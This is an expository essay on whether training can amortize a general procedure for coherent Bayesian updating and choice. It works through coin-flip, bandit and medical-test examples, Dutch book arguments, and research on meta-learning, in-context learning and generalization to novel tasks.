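# Can training amortize a general procedure for coherent choice? Meta-learning, in-context learning and novelty

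## Storing answers and learning procedures: the basic distinction

A system that has to make many decisions can use direct computation, working out each response afresh by search, explicit inference or step-by-step reasoning. It can also use amortization, doing most of the computation once, in training, so that later cases need little. Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, rely heavily on amortization. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using an enormous number of examples, and the trained network then turns each new input into an output quickly.

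A system that has only learned good responses to the situations in its training may do badly in others. But training might also teach a more general procedure for revising beliefs in light of evidence and choosing among options, which could in principle work in situations nobody foresaw. Researchers disagree about whether training can do this, and about how well the resulting procedure would work in situations unlike those it was learned from.

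### Paying in advance

Suppose that training takes 1,000,000 units of computation, that the trained system then answers each query with 1 unit, and that computing an answer directly takes 100 units. For n queries, the trained system uses 1,000,000 + n units in total, including training, and direct computation uses 100n. The totals are equal at n = 1,000,000/99, or about 10,100 queries. Someone with 500 queries should therefore compute each answer directly, but someone with a million would use a fiftieth of the computation by training first.

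Real margins can be much wider. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives timings for a variational autoencoder, a network that infers the hidden variables behind each image it processes. Solving a batch of 1,024 of these problems from scratch took 8 seconds, and the trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

A trained mapping may give worse answers than direct computation, however. Let Q(x, a) be the quality of answer a in case x. Given enough time, direct computation finds the best a for each x separately. Training searches for a single mapping f that maximizes the average of Q(x, f(x)), which can never exceed the average from optimizing each case separately. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) calls the shortfall the "amortization gap". Because the gap is an average over the training data, a mapping can have a tiny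 gap and still give a very bad answer in a case that makes up a millionth of those data.

The term "amortized inference" comes from work on probabilistic reasoning in the early 2010s, although Amos points out that researchers in reinforcement learning and other fields had arrived at similar methods without the name. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) asked how people can recognize a word or a face within a few hundred milliseconds. Models that treat perception as probabilistic inference describe people well, but that kind of inference is slow on a computer. The paper's answer was that people and robots meet many similar inference problems and need not solve each from scratch.

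Their method starts from a model that runs from causes to observations (lighting and surface colour together produce the brightness that reaches the eye). It learns conditional probabilities in the reverse direction, so that it can quickly guess a likely cause from an observation. A conventional sampling algorithm then accepts or rejects each guess using a rule that corrects for bad ones, so this early system already combined learned guesses with direct computation. In one test, on a network of 120 variables, they trained the system on ten inference problems and tried it on a different one. With little training, its large guesses did worse than ordinary sampling because the algorithm rejected so many of them. With more training, it reached accurate answers sooner.

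In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested whether people also reuse earlier computations. They told 146 participants about a chain of command in which an enemy was bribing officers. An officer would defect with probability 0.7 if his superior defected and 0.3 if his superior stayed loyal. Half the participants answered a simple question before a harder question that contained it, and the other half answered the harder one first. When the simple question came first, a person's answer to it helped to predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, participants responded faster when reuse was possible. The effect is modest, but it suggests that people store intermediate results and use them in later reasoning.

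Most systems that use direct computation now combine it with amortization. Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, uses board games as an example. A chess program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas a purely amortized player would have to train on millions of games. AlphaGo, the Go program, used a trained network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search to choose which move to play.

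### Counting coin flips

Training can store what it learns in very different forms. One example is learning to predict each next flip of a coin with an unknown bias. The crudest solution is a table that stores an answer for every possible history of flips. For histories of up to 20 flips, including the empty one, the table needs 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 rows.

Nearly all of those rows are redundant. If the bias is fixed, the order of the flips carries no information, so heads-then-tails should lead to the same prediction as tails-then-heads. A learner that keeps only the number of heads and the number of tails needs 1 + 2 + … + 21 = 231 states. A single rule gives the probability of heads in every state as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). This is the correct Bayesian prediction for someone who began by thinking every bias equally likely. After 14 heads in 20 flips, it gives 15/22, or about 0.68. If flip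 21 then comes up heads, the table has no row for the new history, but the rule still gives a prediction of 16/23, or about 0.70. A procedure, as used here, is a rule like this one that turns evidence and options into beliefs or choices, whereas a stored answer applies to only one case.

The usual way to find such a rule through training, without a programmer writing it in, is meta-learning, which means training a system across many tasks so that it becomes better at learning a new one. A task here is a single data source or decision problem, such as one coin, and the task distribution gives the probability of each task appearing in training. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this with coins. For each coin, they drew a bias at random, generated ten flips, and had a small network with a memory predict each flip from those before it, without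 telling it the bias. They penalized the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result, and adjusted its weights before moving on to a new coin. After 100,000 such sequences, they plotted the network's memory states and found a lattice that closely resembled the theoretical one for a learner that only counts heads and tails.

Good predictions alone would have been weak evidence that the network had learned a procedure, because there are only 1,024 different sequences of ten flips, and 100,000 training sequences were enough to fill in a table of answers. The layout of the network's memory is stronger evidence, since histories that differ only in order produced nearly the same memory state. But Ortega and colleagues warn that training does not force a network into the most compact solution, and that its accuracy on sequences longer than those in training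 depends on how well it generalizes. The written formula works at flip 21 by construction, but a network trained on ten-flip sequences would have to be tested there.

After training, the weights of such a network stay fixed, and it adapts only through its memory as the flips come in. Adapting to examples in the input without changing the weights is called in-context learning. The system's predictions from those examples depend on the task distribution, which serves as a fully trained learner's prior. The formula above is right when every bias is equally common among the training coins. If the training coins had clustered around fairness (say, in a beta distribution with both parameters at 50), the right response to 14 heads in 20 flips would be 64/120, about 0.53, because most of the surplus heads would be attributable to luck.

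The approach scales well beyond coins. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a network called TabPFN to fill in missing entries in spreadsheets. They trained it for two weeks on eight graphics processors, using around 100 million artificial datasets, each from a randomly generated web of causes and effects. Given a new real dataset of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN learned from the completed rows and predicted the rest in one pass. On classification problems, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Ignoring differences in hardware, the time saved matches the two weeks of training after about 84 datasets. It is encouraging that TabPFN worked on real spreadsheets, which did not come from the artificial generator, though the generator was designed to imitate the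 quirks of real data.

Generalizing beyond stored cases has its own drawback, as results from Stuhlmüller and colleagues show. One version of their system kept plain frequency tables, which converge on the right probabilities given enough data but have no entry for a combination of values that never occurred in the data. Another version fitted a regression, which gives an estimate for every combination. The regression did clearly better with few training examples, but the table did better with many, because the true probabilities did not quite have the shape that the regression assumed.

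### Coherence and accuracy

Beliefs and choices are coherent when they are consistent with one probability distribution and one preference ordering. The classic test for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities but together guarantee the agent a loss. Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not. If the agent buys both, it pays 1.10 and gets back 1.00, because exactly one ticket will win. It therefore loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

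The example illustrates a general theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms of probability is open to such a set of bets. The entry also describes a converse theorem from 1955, which shows that prices obeying the axioms are safe from it, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. The loss is only potential, since an incoherent agent can decline to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Researchers dispute whether such theorems constrain capable agents at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that they create some pressure towards coherence, of unknown strength, but don't make it necessary.

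Coherence does not imply accuracy. An agent that prices rain at 0.90 and no rain at 0.10 is coherent, but if it rains on 55 days in 100, its prices are badly wrong. The agent with prices of 0.60 and 0.50 is incoherent, but each of its prices is within 0.05 of the true frequency. In the bribery experiment, participants who could reuse an earlier answer gave later answers that were more consistent with it, by the rules of probability, than participants who could not. Reuse also carried over any error in the earlier answer.

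Coherent choice can also require a lot of computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that many utility functions are intractable to maximize coherently, and gives the example of someone who prefers road networks that allow a round trip below a certain cost. Even checking whether a given network qualifies means solving a version of the travelling salesperson problem, which is notoriously hard. If coherence takes this much computation for each new choice, it is attractive to do the work during training instead, provided that what is learned carries over to new choices.

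### The long tail

In most domains, a few situations are common and a great many are rare. Memory is limited, so a system that stores answers should prioritize those for common situations, as Gershman and Goodman recommend. It then has no stored answers for the rare situations, which together may make up a large share of what it encounters.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates the "missing mass", which is the chance that the next item will be entirely new. It equals the share of a sample made up of items that occurred exactly once, so if that share is a fifth, the chance of a new item is about a fifth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the idea to facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a language model's training text appear only once, they expect the model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays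 before any further training to correct its errors. The result assumes that the model answers, since one that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors.

It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't reveal a stranger's. But Kalai and colleagues observe that language models seldom misspell, because spelling has a pattern they can learn. Stored answers therefore fail throughout the long tail, but a procedure can still work on rare cases that follow the same rules as common ones. The coin rule, for example, handles a history of flips that has never occurred before as easily as any other.

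Yet the coin rule also fails on some unusual inputs. Given twenty flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails, it assigns a probability of 11/22, or one half, to heads on the next flip. It cannot detect this obvious pattern because it ignores the order of the flips, which was the right approach for every coin in its task distribution. Its predictions are still coherent. It is an open question whether a procedure learned from a much broader range of tasks would avoid this problem or only run into it later.

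One view is that broad enough training produces a general procedure for updating beliefs, because ideal training provably yields a Bayesian mixture predictor. Such a predictor averages the candidate tasks' predictions, weighting each task by its probability given the evidence. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found trained networks that came close to this ideal. Sceptics answer that a learned procedure faces the same problem with novelty, because it is itself a function fitted to training data and, as Millidge argues, its behaviour on new inputs depends on how well that function generalizes. Others would leave novel cases to direct computation, with training supplying the first guesses and habits of reasoning that make that computation practical.

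## The view that training can produce a general updating procedure

To build a reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, a designer normally has to write down the hypotheses worth considering, give each a starting probability, and find a way to compute the updates, which is too slow to do exactly for most realistic problems. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that the designer can instead just supply examples from many tasks, and that a network trained to predict them well enough will behave as though it contained the Bayesian reasoner. They concluded that a slow learning system, given enough data and computation, can acquire "an entire reasoning procedure" as well as a model of its environment. They also suggested that principles of rationality need not exist in a system from the start, because they can emerge as it interacts with the world.

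### Why log loss favours Bayesian prediction

The argument starts by extending the training loop used for the coins to any family of tasks. The designer draws a task τ with probability w(τ), lets it generate a sequence of observations x, and trains the network to predict each observation from the earlier ones, without giving it τ. The penalty is again the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual observation.

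Multiplying the network's successive predictions gives q(x), the probability it assigns to the whole sequence. If task τ produces x with probability p(x|τ), the average loss is

Σ_τ w(τ) Σ_x p(x|τ) [−log q(x)].

The network's prediction q(x) does not depend on τ, so the only thing that matters about the tasks is their weighted average, m(x) = Σ_τ w(τ) p(x|τ). This is the Bayesian mixture, the probability of seeing x for someone who knows the task distribution but not the task. The average loss is therefore −Σ_x m(x) log q(x), and adding and subtracting Σ_x m(x) log m(x) splits it into two parts:

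average loss = −Σ_x m(x) log m(x) + Σ_x m(x) log [m(x)/q(x)].

The left-hand term is the entropy of the mixture. It measures how unpredictable the data are to anyone who does not know the task, and training cannot reduce it. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network from the mixture, which is never negative and equals zero only when q and m agree on every sequence. The best network is therefore the Bayesian mixture predictor. Ortega and colleagues gave the argument in terms of cross-entropy. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) both express the network's excess loss as this divergence.

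Log loss penalizes both a network that ignores the evidence and one that overreacts to it. Suppose that half the training coins land heads 80% of the time, the other half land heads 20% of the time, and each sequence has two flips. The mixture of the two kinds of coin assigns 0.34 to two heads, 0.34 to two tails and 0.16 to each of the mixed orders. Its average loss is 1.90 bits. A network that always gave heads a probability of one half would average 2.00 bits. A network that treated one head as proof of a heads-heavy coin, and one tail as proof of the opposite, would average 1.96 bits.

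After one head, the mixture predicts another with probability 0.68. The general formula for its next prediction is:

m(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_τ w(τ | x_<t) p(x_t | τ, x_<t), with w(τ | x_<t) proportional to w(τ) p(x_<t | τ).

Here x_<t is everything observed before step t. A task's posterior weight depends on how common it was in training and how well it fits the observations so far. A head is four times as likely from the heads-heavy coin, so seeing one moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The predicted probability of another head is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second head moves the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06 and the prediction to 0.76.

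The mixture also adapts quickly. Because m(x) is at least w(τ)p(x|τ), the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of a predictor given the task by at most log₂(1/w(τ)) bits. For a task that makes up a thousandth of training, that limit is about 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) use this to explain in-context learning. A network can reach the minimum loss only if it infers the task from its input about as fast as the evidence allows.

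The proof assumes that some setting of the weights can represent the mixture and that training finds that setting. Both are large assumptions, and a real network satisfies them only approximately. The error this approximation causes on rare tasks is a separate problem.

### Bets priced from a mixture

An exact mixture also satisfies the Dutch book standard of coherence. Suppose an agent prices every ticket at its average payoff under m. Each purchase or sale then has an average net gain of zero, and so does any finite set of them. This holds even if a bookmaker sees some flips before choosing the next bet, because the agent's new price is the average payoff given those flips. A set of bets that guaranteed a loss would have a negative average gain, so no such set exists.

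An agent with the wrong updating rule can lose money however the flips land. Suppose it prices a ticket paying 1 on two heads at 0.34, as the mixture does, but prices heads on the second flip at 0.80 after seeing heads on the first. A bookmaker who knows this can buy the two-heads ticket from the agent for 0.34 and sell it a ticket for 0.40 that pays 0.80 if the first flip is heads. If the first flip is tails, the agent has lost 0.06. If it is heads, the agent collects 0.80 and spends it on a ticket paying 1 if the second flip is also heads. That ticket cancels the one it sold, so it has again lost 0.06. If the agent used the mixture's figure of 0.68 instead of 0.80, the same scheme would yield nothing.

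But this kind of coherence is easy to achieve. The jumpy agent would have been safe from a Dutch book if it had priced two heads at 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 from the start. Any network whose next-step probabilities add up to one defines a single distribution over whole sequences, and bets priced from that distribution admit no Dutch book even if the weights are random. Training on log loss selects the coherent distribution that matches the tasks, so the case for learned updating rests more on accuracy than on coherence. A network can still be incoherent if it answers questions about compound events separately instead of multiplying its own step-by-step predictions. Experiments would have to show whether language models do this.

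### How fixed weights can carry out an update

Training can teach a network to make Bayesian predictions without ever computing Bayes' rule because, as Ortega and colleagues explain, the frequencies in the training examples already reflect it. In a million two-flip sequences from the two kinds of coin, about 500,000 begin with heads. About 340,000 of those continue with heads, because heads-heavy coins are overrepresented among sequences that begin with heads. A network that learns how often each continuation follows each beginning will therefore learn the posterior prediction of 0.68, so a difficult problem of probabilistic inference becomes one of fitting a curve to data.

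The update takes place in the network's memory. At each step, one fixed function takes the latest observation and the previous memory state, and produces a prediction and a new memory state, which makes the network a state machine. To predict optimally, it must hold in memory a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to predicting the future, such as the counts of heads and tails for a coin. For noisy measurements of an unknown quantity, where the amount of noise is known and the prior is a bell curve, a running estimate and its precision are enough. If p is the current precision, k the precision of one measurement and e the current estimate, a measurement y changes e to (pe + ky)/(p + k) and p to p + k. The same rule applies to every measurement, including values that never occurred in training.

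A Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has access to the whole input rather than compressing the past into a running state in this way. Li and Teng treat that input as its memory.

This account also indicates when the approach will be difficult. When many histories require the same predictions, as with sequences of coin flips that differ only in order, the network can treat them alike and apply what it learns from one to the rest. In the worst case, every history requires a different response, and Ortega and colleagues note that the number of cases to learn then grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A compact updating procedure is therefore possible only if the tasks are regular enough.

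### From prediction to choice

Choosing is harder than predicting, because an action can be worth taking for the information it provides. The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines whose payout rates are not fully known. Suppose a player knows that machine A pays 1 on 55% of pulls, while machine B's rate could be anything from 0 to 100% with equal probability. With one pull left, A is better, since B pays 0.50 on average. With two pulls left, pulling A twice yields 1.10 on average. If the player starts with B, the first pull yields 0.50 on average. Half the time it wins, which raises B's expected payout to 2/3, so the player stays with B. Otherwise the player switches to A. The expected total is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.108, so the player should start with B even though A has the higher expected payout on the first pull.

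Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train a network for such problems. If the designer has an expert policy for every training task, the network can learn to predict what the expert would do without being told which task it faces. The result is Thompson sampling, in which the network in effect draws a task at random from the posterior and acts as that task's expert would. This policy explores, but it does not generally maximize reward. The second method needs no experts, because the network learns to estimate the total future reward from each action. It begins by acting almost at random and gradually favours the actions with the highest estimates. If training succeeds, its policy maximizes expected reward under the task distribution, so it gives up immediate reward for information exactly when doing so raises expected total reward.

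Mikulik and colleagues tested these claims on 14 kinds of task simple enough that the ideal solution can be computed. Ten were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with three-sided dice, two with exponentially distributed quantities and two with normally distributed ones. Tasks of the same type differed in their priors. For example, one set of coins had uniformly distributed biases, and another consisted mostly of coins that favoured the same side. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, of which two gave a fixed reward with unknown probability and two gave normally distributed rewards. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters.

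The networks were LSTMs, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The prediction networks had 32-unit layers and trained for 10 million steps, while the bandit networks had 256-unit layers and trained for 100 million steps on reward alone. For comparison, the researchers programmed the exact Bayesian predictor for each prediction task. For the bandits they used Gittins indices, which score each machine based on its own record and the value of learning more about it. The ideal player pulls the machine with the higher index.

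They first compared the networks' behaviour with the ideal, using 500 episodes and ten separately trained networks per task. For prediction, they added up the divergence between the network's probabilities and the exact ones at each step. For bandits, they compared the rewards earned, because several policies can be equally good. By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal. The bandit result is evidence that the networks were as successful as the ideal, but they could have made different choices where those were equally good.

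During training, networks that began with different random weights behaved differently at first and then converged on the Bayesian solution. Each network mastered different stages of an episode at different times. The convergence matters because a single good network might have been an accident, whereas the derivation predicts that all successful runs will reach the same solution.

Finally, the researchers asked whether the networks worked in the same way as the Bayesian solutions. One state machine simulates another if the other's states can be consistently translated into its own so that both make the same transitions and give the same outputs. To look for approximate translations, the researchers reduced each LSTM's memory to the few dimensions that the exact solution needs, which still captured 88–97% of its variation. They then trained a small network to translate between the two sets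 of states and tested it on 500 new episodes.

The Bayesian machines simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks were less good at simulating the Bayesian machines. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this was because the networks' memories kept unnecessary detail. An exact coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but an LSTM may be in two different states, and no translation can map the single Bayesian state to both. The networks had apparently learned to give nearly the right answers without fully learning that order is irrelevant.

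In the bandit tasks, even untrained control networks had states that translated fairly well into Bayesian ones. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state, and a translator can recover the counts from that state. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the match between outputs after training is stronger evidence.

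The bandit results are a real achievement in choice under uncertainty. Nobody gave the networks a prior, a rule for updating it or a plan for exploring, yet training on reward produced policies about as good as the best that theory can provide. But every test task came from the same prior as the training tasks. Even a test coin with a bias not seen in training came from the same population of coins. The only departure from the training conditions was running episodes for 30 steps instead of 20, which the networks handled well. The reward was also fixed in advance, so the networks never had to work out how much a new kind of outcome was worth.

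Later experiments used harder data. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues describe networks trained on coins whose bias changes without warning, so a good predictor must also judge when to discard old evidence. Over 256 flips, the networks' total loss was within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's. Networks trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as did the exact algorithm designed for the original pattern. This is good evidence that the networks had learned the prior as well as the updating rule, but it also means their procedure was fitted to a particular kind of change.

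### Reading language models as Bayesian

Early large language models learned from examples in their prompts, even though nobody had trained them on labelled families of tasks. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most likely continuation. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that ordinary text contains something like tasks. Each document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, and a model must infer it to predict the document well. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same inference lets the model complete the pattern. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them as the first to interpret language models' in-context learning this way.

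Prompts do not look like the training text, which is a difficulty for this proposal. A prompt may jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, but biographies do not. Xie and colleagues modelled documents as coming from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which unseen states follow one another at random and emit words. Each concept sets its own probabilities of moving between states. They proved that an ideal predictor still identifies the right concept as the examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the joins between examples destroy. The proof assumes that the predictor fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept belongs to it.

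They then trained networks on an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In one setting with 64 examples, a 16-layer Transformer reached 85% and an LSTM 96%. When the training data contained only one concept, extra examples did not help, which supports the idea that in-context learning comes from having to infer concepts. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. An updater that treated the examples as independent would give the same answer in any order. However, the examples are not independent under this training distribution, so even the exact mixture might be somewhat sensitive to their order.

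In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) have since made the account more quantitative. They split a network's expected squared error into its average squared distance from the ideal Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. More training can reduce only the distance, while the uncertainty falls only as the prompt supplies more examples. They also prove that, when the data distinguish the types of task well enough, the extra error from not knowing the type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In an experiment with a mixture of linear and non-linear curves, a small GPT-2-style Transformer closely matched the exact mixture predictor, and after a few examples it came close to a predictor given the type of curve. The test prompts again came from the training mixture.

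Nobody can make the same comparison for a large language model, because nobody can write down the mixture behind internet text. Genewein and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that limited data, limited capacity and imperfect training may keep such models from the ideal, but they expect models to approach it as they improve. In their 2026 review, they argue that measured departures from Bayesian updating in language models do not refute the theory, because it predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't establish how close any particular model comes to that optimum.

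### New cases as new data

On this view, a new case is usually just new data for the same rule, as an unfamiliar history of flips is for the coin rule. Genewein and colleagues therefore do not count a coin bias that never appeared in training as "substantially" novel if the training biases were spread uniformly. They count a task as substantially novel only if it had no weight in the training mixture and requires behaviour unlike that required by any task in the mixture.

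What counts as novel therefore depends on the task distribution. Suppose a fair coin gives 52 heads in 100 flips. A mixture predictor trained on uniformly distributed biases puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 53/102, or 0.52. For the predictor trained only on the 80% and 20% coins, each surplus head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, so a surplus of four makes them 256 to 1, and the prediction is 0.80. If the next four flips are tails, the prediction falls to 0.50, and four more tails take it to 0.20. This predictor stays coherent and applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but more data will not make its predictions settle near 0.50, because no hypothesis in its mixture describes a fair coin.

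The natural remedy is a broader task distribution, which in the theoretical limit would cover every computable data source. Genewein and colleagues argue in the 2026 review that the variety of text, code and mathematics used to train language models is a step toward such breadth, and that tasks that seem novel may therefore be familiar to the model. They concede that the theory provides no guarantees for inputs outside the training distribution, where a network may differ from the exact Bayesian predictor by any amount.

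For language models, this makes the claim about novelty hard to test. If a model succeeds on a strange task, its training mixture may have covered that task, and a failure may only mean that the mixture didn't. Artificial data avoid the problem because the experimenter knows what the mixture contained. When Xie and colleagues gave a small Transformer prompts from five concepts outside its training family, in-context learning failed. A defender of the view can reply that the model was trained on only five concepts, far too few to teach it anything general.

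## The view that novelty returns at the level of procedures

A network trained on fifty concepts instead of five would cover more kinds of prompt, but an experimenter could still test it on a concept outside the fifty. Sceptics about learned procedures think this problem never goes away, because training selects a procedure that works on some collection of tasks, and that procedure may be wrong for others.

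A theorem from the 1990s gives this view some support. It shows that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, as Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) explain in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*. Most possible problems have no pattern and nobody needs to solve them, so the theorem is less damaging than it sounds. But it does mean that a learning procedure can be general only relative to some assumptions about the world, and a trained network gets those assumptions largely from its training tasks.

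### Behaviour on new inputs

Millidge begins his argument in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* by comparing what direct and amortized optimizers can do in unfamiliar cases. A chess program that searches can keep examining moves for as long as its computer allows, and may settle on one unlike any it has played before. An amortized player evaluates a function fixed by training, so how it plays in a strange position depends entirely on how that function generalizes. Millidge thinks current neural networks almost certainly cannot generalize arbitrarily far from their training data, and suspects the same is true of function approximation in general.

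More computation does not remove the difficulty. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one learns the best possible model of the solutions in its dataset. Millidge gives the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves a currently unsolved problem. A better model of today's text would give a better imitation of today's speculation about the problem. But this applies only to a model that imitates text, since training that rewards correct answers can favour solutions that appear nowhere in the text.

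The argument applies to learned procedures as well as learned answers. An updating rule stored in a network is also a function, from a history of observations to a prediction, and training has tested it only on histories that the training tasks produced. Amos notes that a deployed model will probably face a different distribution of problems than it did in training, and lists this as a topic that needs more research.

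Millidge finds some reassurance here, because an amortized system should mostly behave as it has before, and its generalization should improve predictably with scale. One commenter doubted that the improvement would be predictable, because the known scaling laws describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the ways in which new data might differ.

### A coin from outside the range

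Even a perfectly learned procedure can fail in this way. Suppose a learner trains on coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, until its predictions exactly match those of the Bayesian mixture. It must then predict the flips of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time.

Each of its predictions is a weighted average of biases between 0.4 and 0.6, so it can never give heads a probability above 0.6. It starts at 0.50, reaches 0.57 after 19 heads in 20 flips and 0.59 after 95 heads in 100, and then creeps towards 0.6. A learner trained on all biases from 0 to 1 would be at 0.91 and 0.94 at the same two points. Once the restricted learner's prediction is close to 0.6, its average loss per flip is

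−0.95 log₂ 0.6 − 0.05 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.77 bits,

whereas a predictor that used the true bias would lose

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The difference is about 0.48 bits per flip, or 480 bits over a thousand flips, and it continues for ever.

The learner's bets remain coherent because its prices all come from one probability distribution. Someone who knows the coin's bias can buy tickets on heads from the learner at 0.60 and make an average profit of 0.35 per flip. But this is not a Dutch book, since the buyer would lose money on a run of tails.

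The learner's own model gives evidence that something is wrong, since any coin in its range would produce 19 or more heads in 20 flips at most about once in 1,900 attempts. A designer could add a check that flags such improbable data, but the learner would still have no better hypothesis.

A more useful precaution is to broaden the training. If one training coin in every hundred had a bias drawn evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1, the exact mixture would predict heads with probability 0.86 after 19 heads in 20 flips. On ordinary coins, the change would add very little to the total loss on a sequence of any length, at most log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits. Both figures are for an exact mixture, and real networks may learn rare tasks poorly. Broader training also covers only the kind of novelty that the designer thought of, so the learner would still treat a strictly alternating coin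 as fair.

A procedure can also be wrong for a new combination of familiar tasks. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt them by prompting to an equal mixture of 20% and 80% coins. No prompt made them optimal, not even "soft" prompts, which use arbitrary numerical vectors instead of heads and tails. Ordinary prompts act like extra flips, which concentrate probability around a single bias, but the new task requires dividing it between two. Changing the networks' weights can solve the problem.

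### Wrong priors and broken updates

The restricted coin learner updates its wrong prior perfectly, but a real network only approximates the update, and the approximation may break down on unfamiliar data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized Bayesian inference, contrasts such networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a direct method that draws samples from the posterior. Once the sampler has converged, it gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality poorly. A network given data unlike its training simulations may produce an answer that is not a coherent Bayesian update of the model. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) points out that gaps in the training data can arise even when the model is right, because a finite set of simulations may miss some cases the model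 allows.

Suppose a medical test is positive for 80% of people who have a condition and 20% of those who don't. A small network trained only on questions in which 40% to 60% of people have the condition could ignore the base rate and answer 0.80 after every positive result with little error. When the base rate is 40%, for example, the right answer is 0.73. But when the base rate is 5%, a positive result multiplies the odds by four, from 1:19 to 4:19, so the right answer is 0.17 and the network's answer is too high by 0.63.

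This error makes the network's beliefs incoherent as well as inaccurate. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the person has the condition. Before the test, the network prices the ticket at 0.05, the stated base rate. After the test, it prices the ticket at 0.80 if the result is positive and 0.20 if it is negative. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from the network for 0.05 before the test and sell it back for at least 0.20 afterwards, so the network loses at least 0.15 whatever the result.

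It is possible to detect such incoherence without knowing the right answer. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

P(data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(hypothesis | data),

and the result must be the same for every hypothesis. For a positive test, the network's answers imply a probability of 0.8 × 0.05/0.80 = 0.05 if one starts from the hypothesis that the person has the condition, and 0.2 × 0.95/0.20 = 0.95 if one starts from the opposite. The true figure is 0.23. *BayesFlow 2* recommends this kind of disagreement as a measure of approximation error, and notes that training networks to reduce it can make them more robust. But the restricted coin learner would pass the test on every sequence, because a wrong prior does not make its update inconsistent.

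### Human biases in a small network

In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman proposed that some well-known human errors arise in much this way. They trained a neural network on a distribution of probabilistic inference problems and varied its number of hidden units, the internal components that combine its inputs. According to Binz and colleagues, the network reproduced many human biases when it had only one hidden unit, including conservatism (changing one's beliefs too little in response to evidence) and base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to how common something is).

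According to *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, psychologists have often taken conservatism as a sign that people reason in a Bayesian way but with some systematic distortion, and base-rate neglect as a sign that human thinking isn't Bayesian at all. The network's results suggest that both biases could come from a single process, in which a system of limited capacity learns to approximate Bayesian inference.

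The best compromise for a network with little capacity depends on the questions it usually receives. In the medical example, the base rates in training were all similar, so ignoring them caused little error. If the base rates had varied widely and the evidence had usually been weak, it would have been better to underweight the evidence, which would have produced conservatism. In *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, a dissertation that includes this study, Dasgupta (2019) makes the general point that a system that exploits regularities in its past queries makes mistakes when a new query breaks them. Dasgupta also tested new predictions of the theory in experiments with people.

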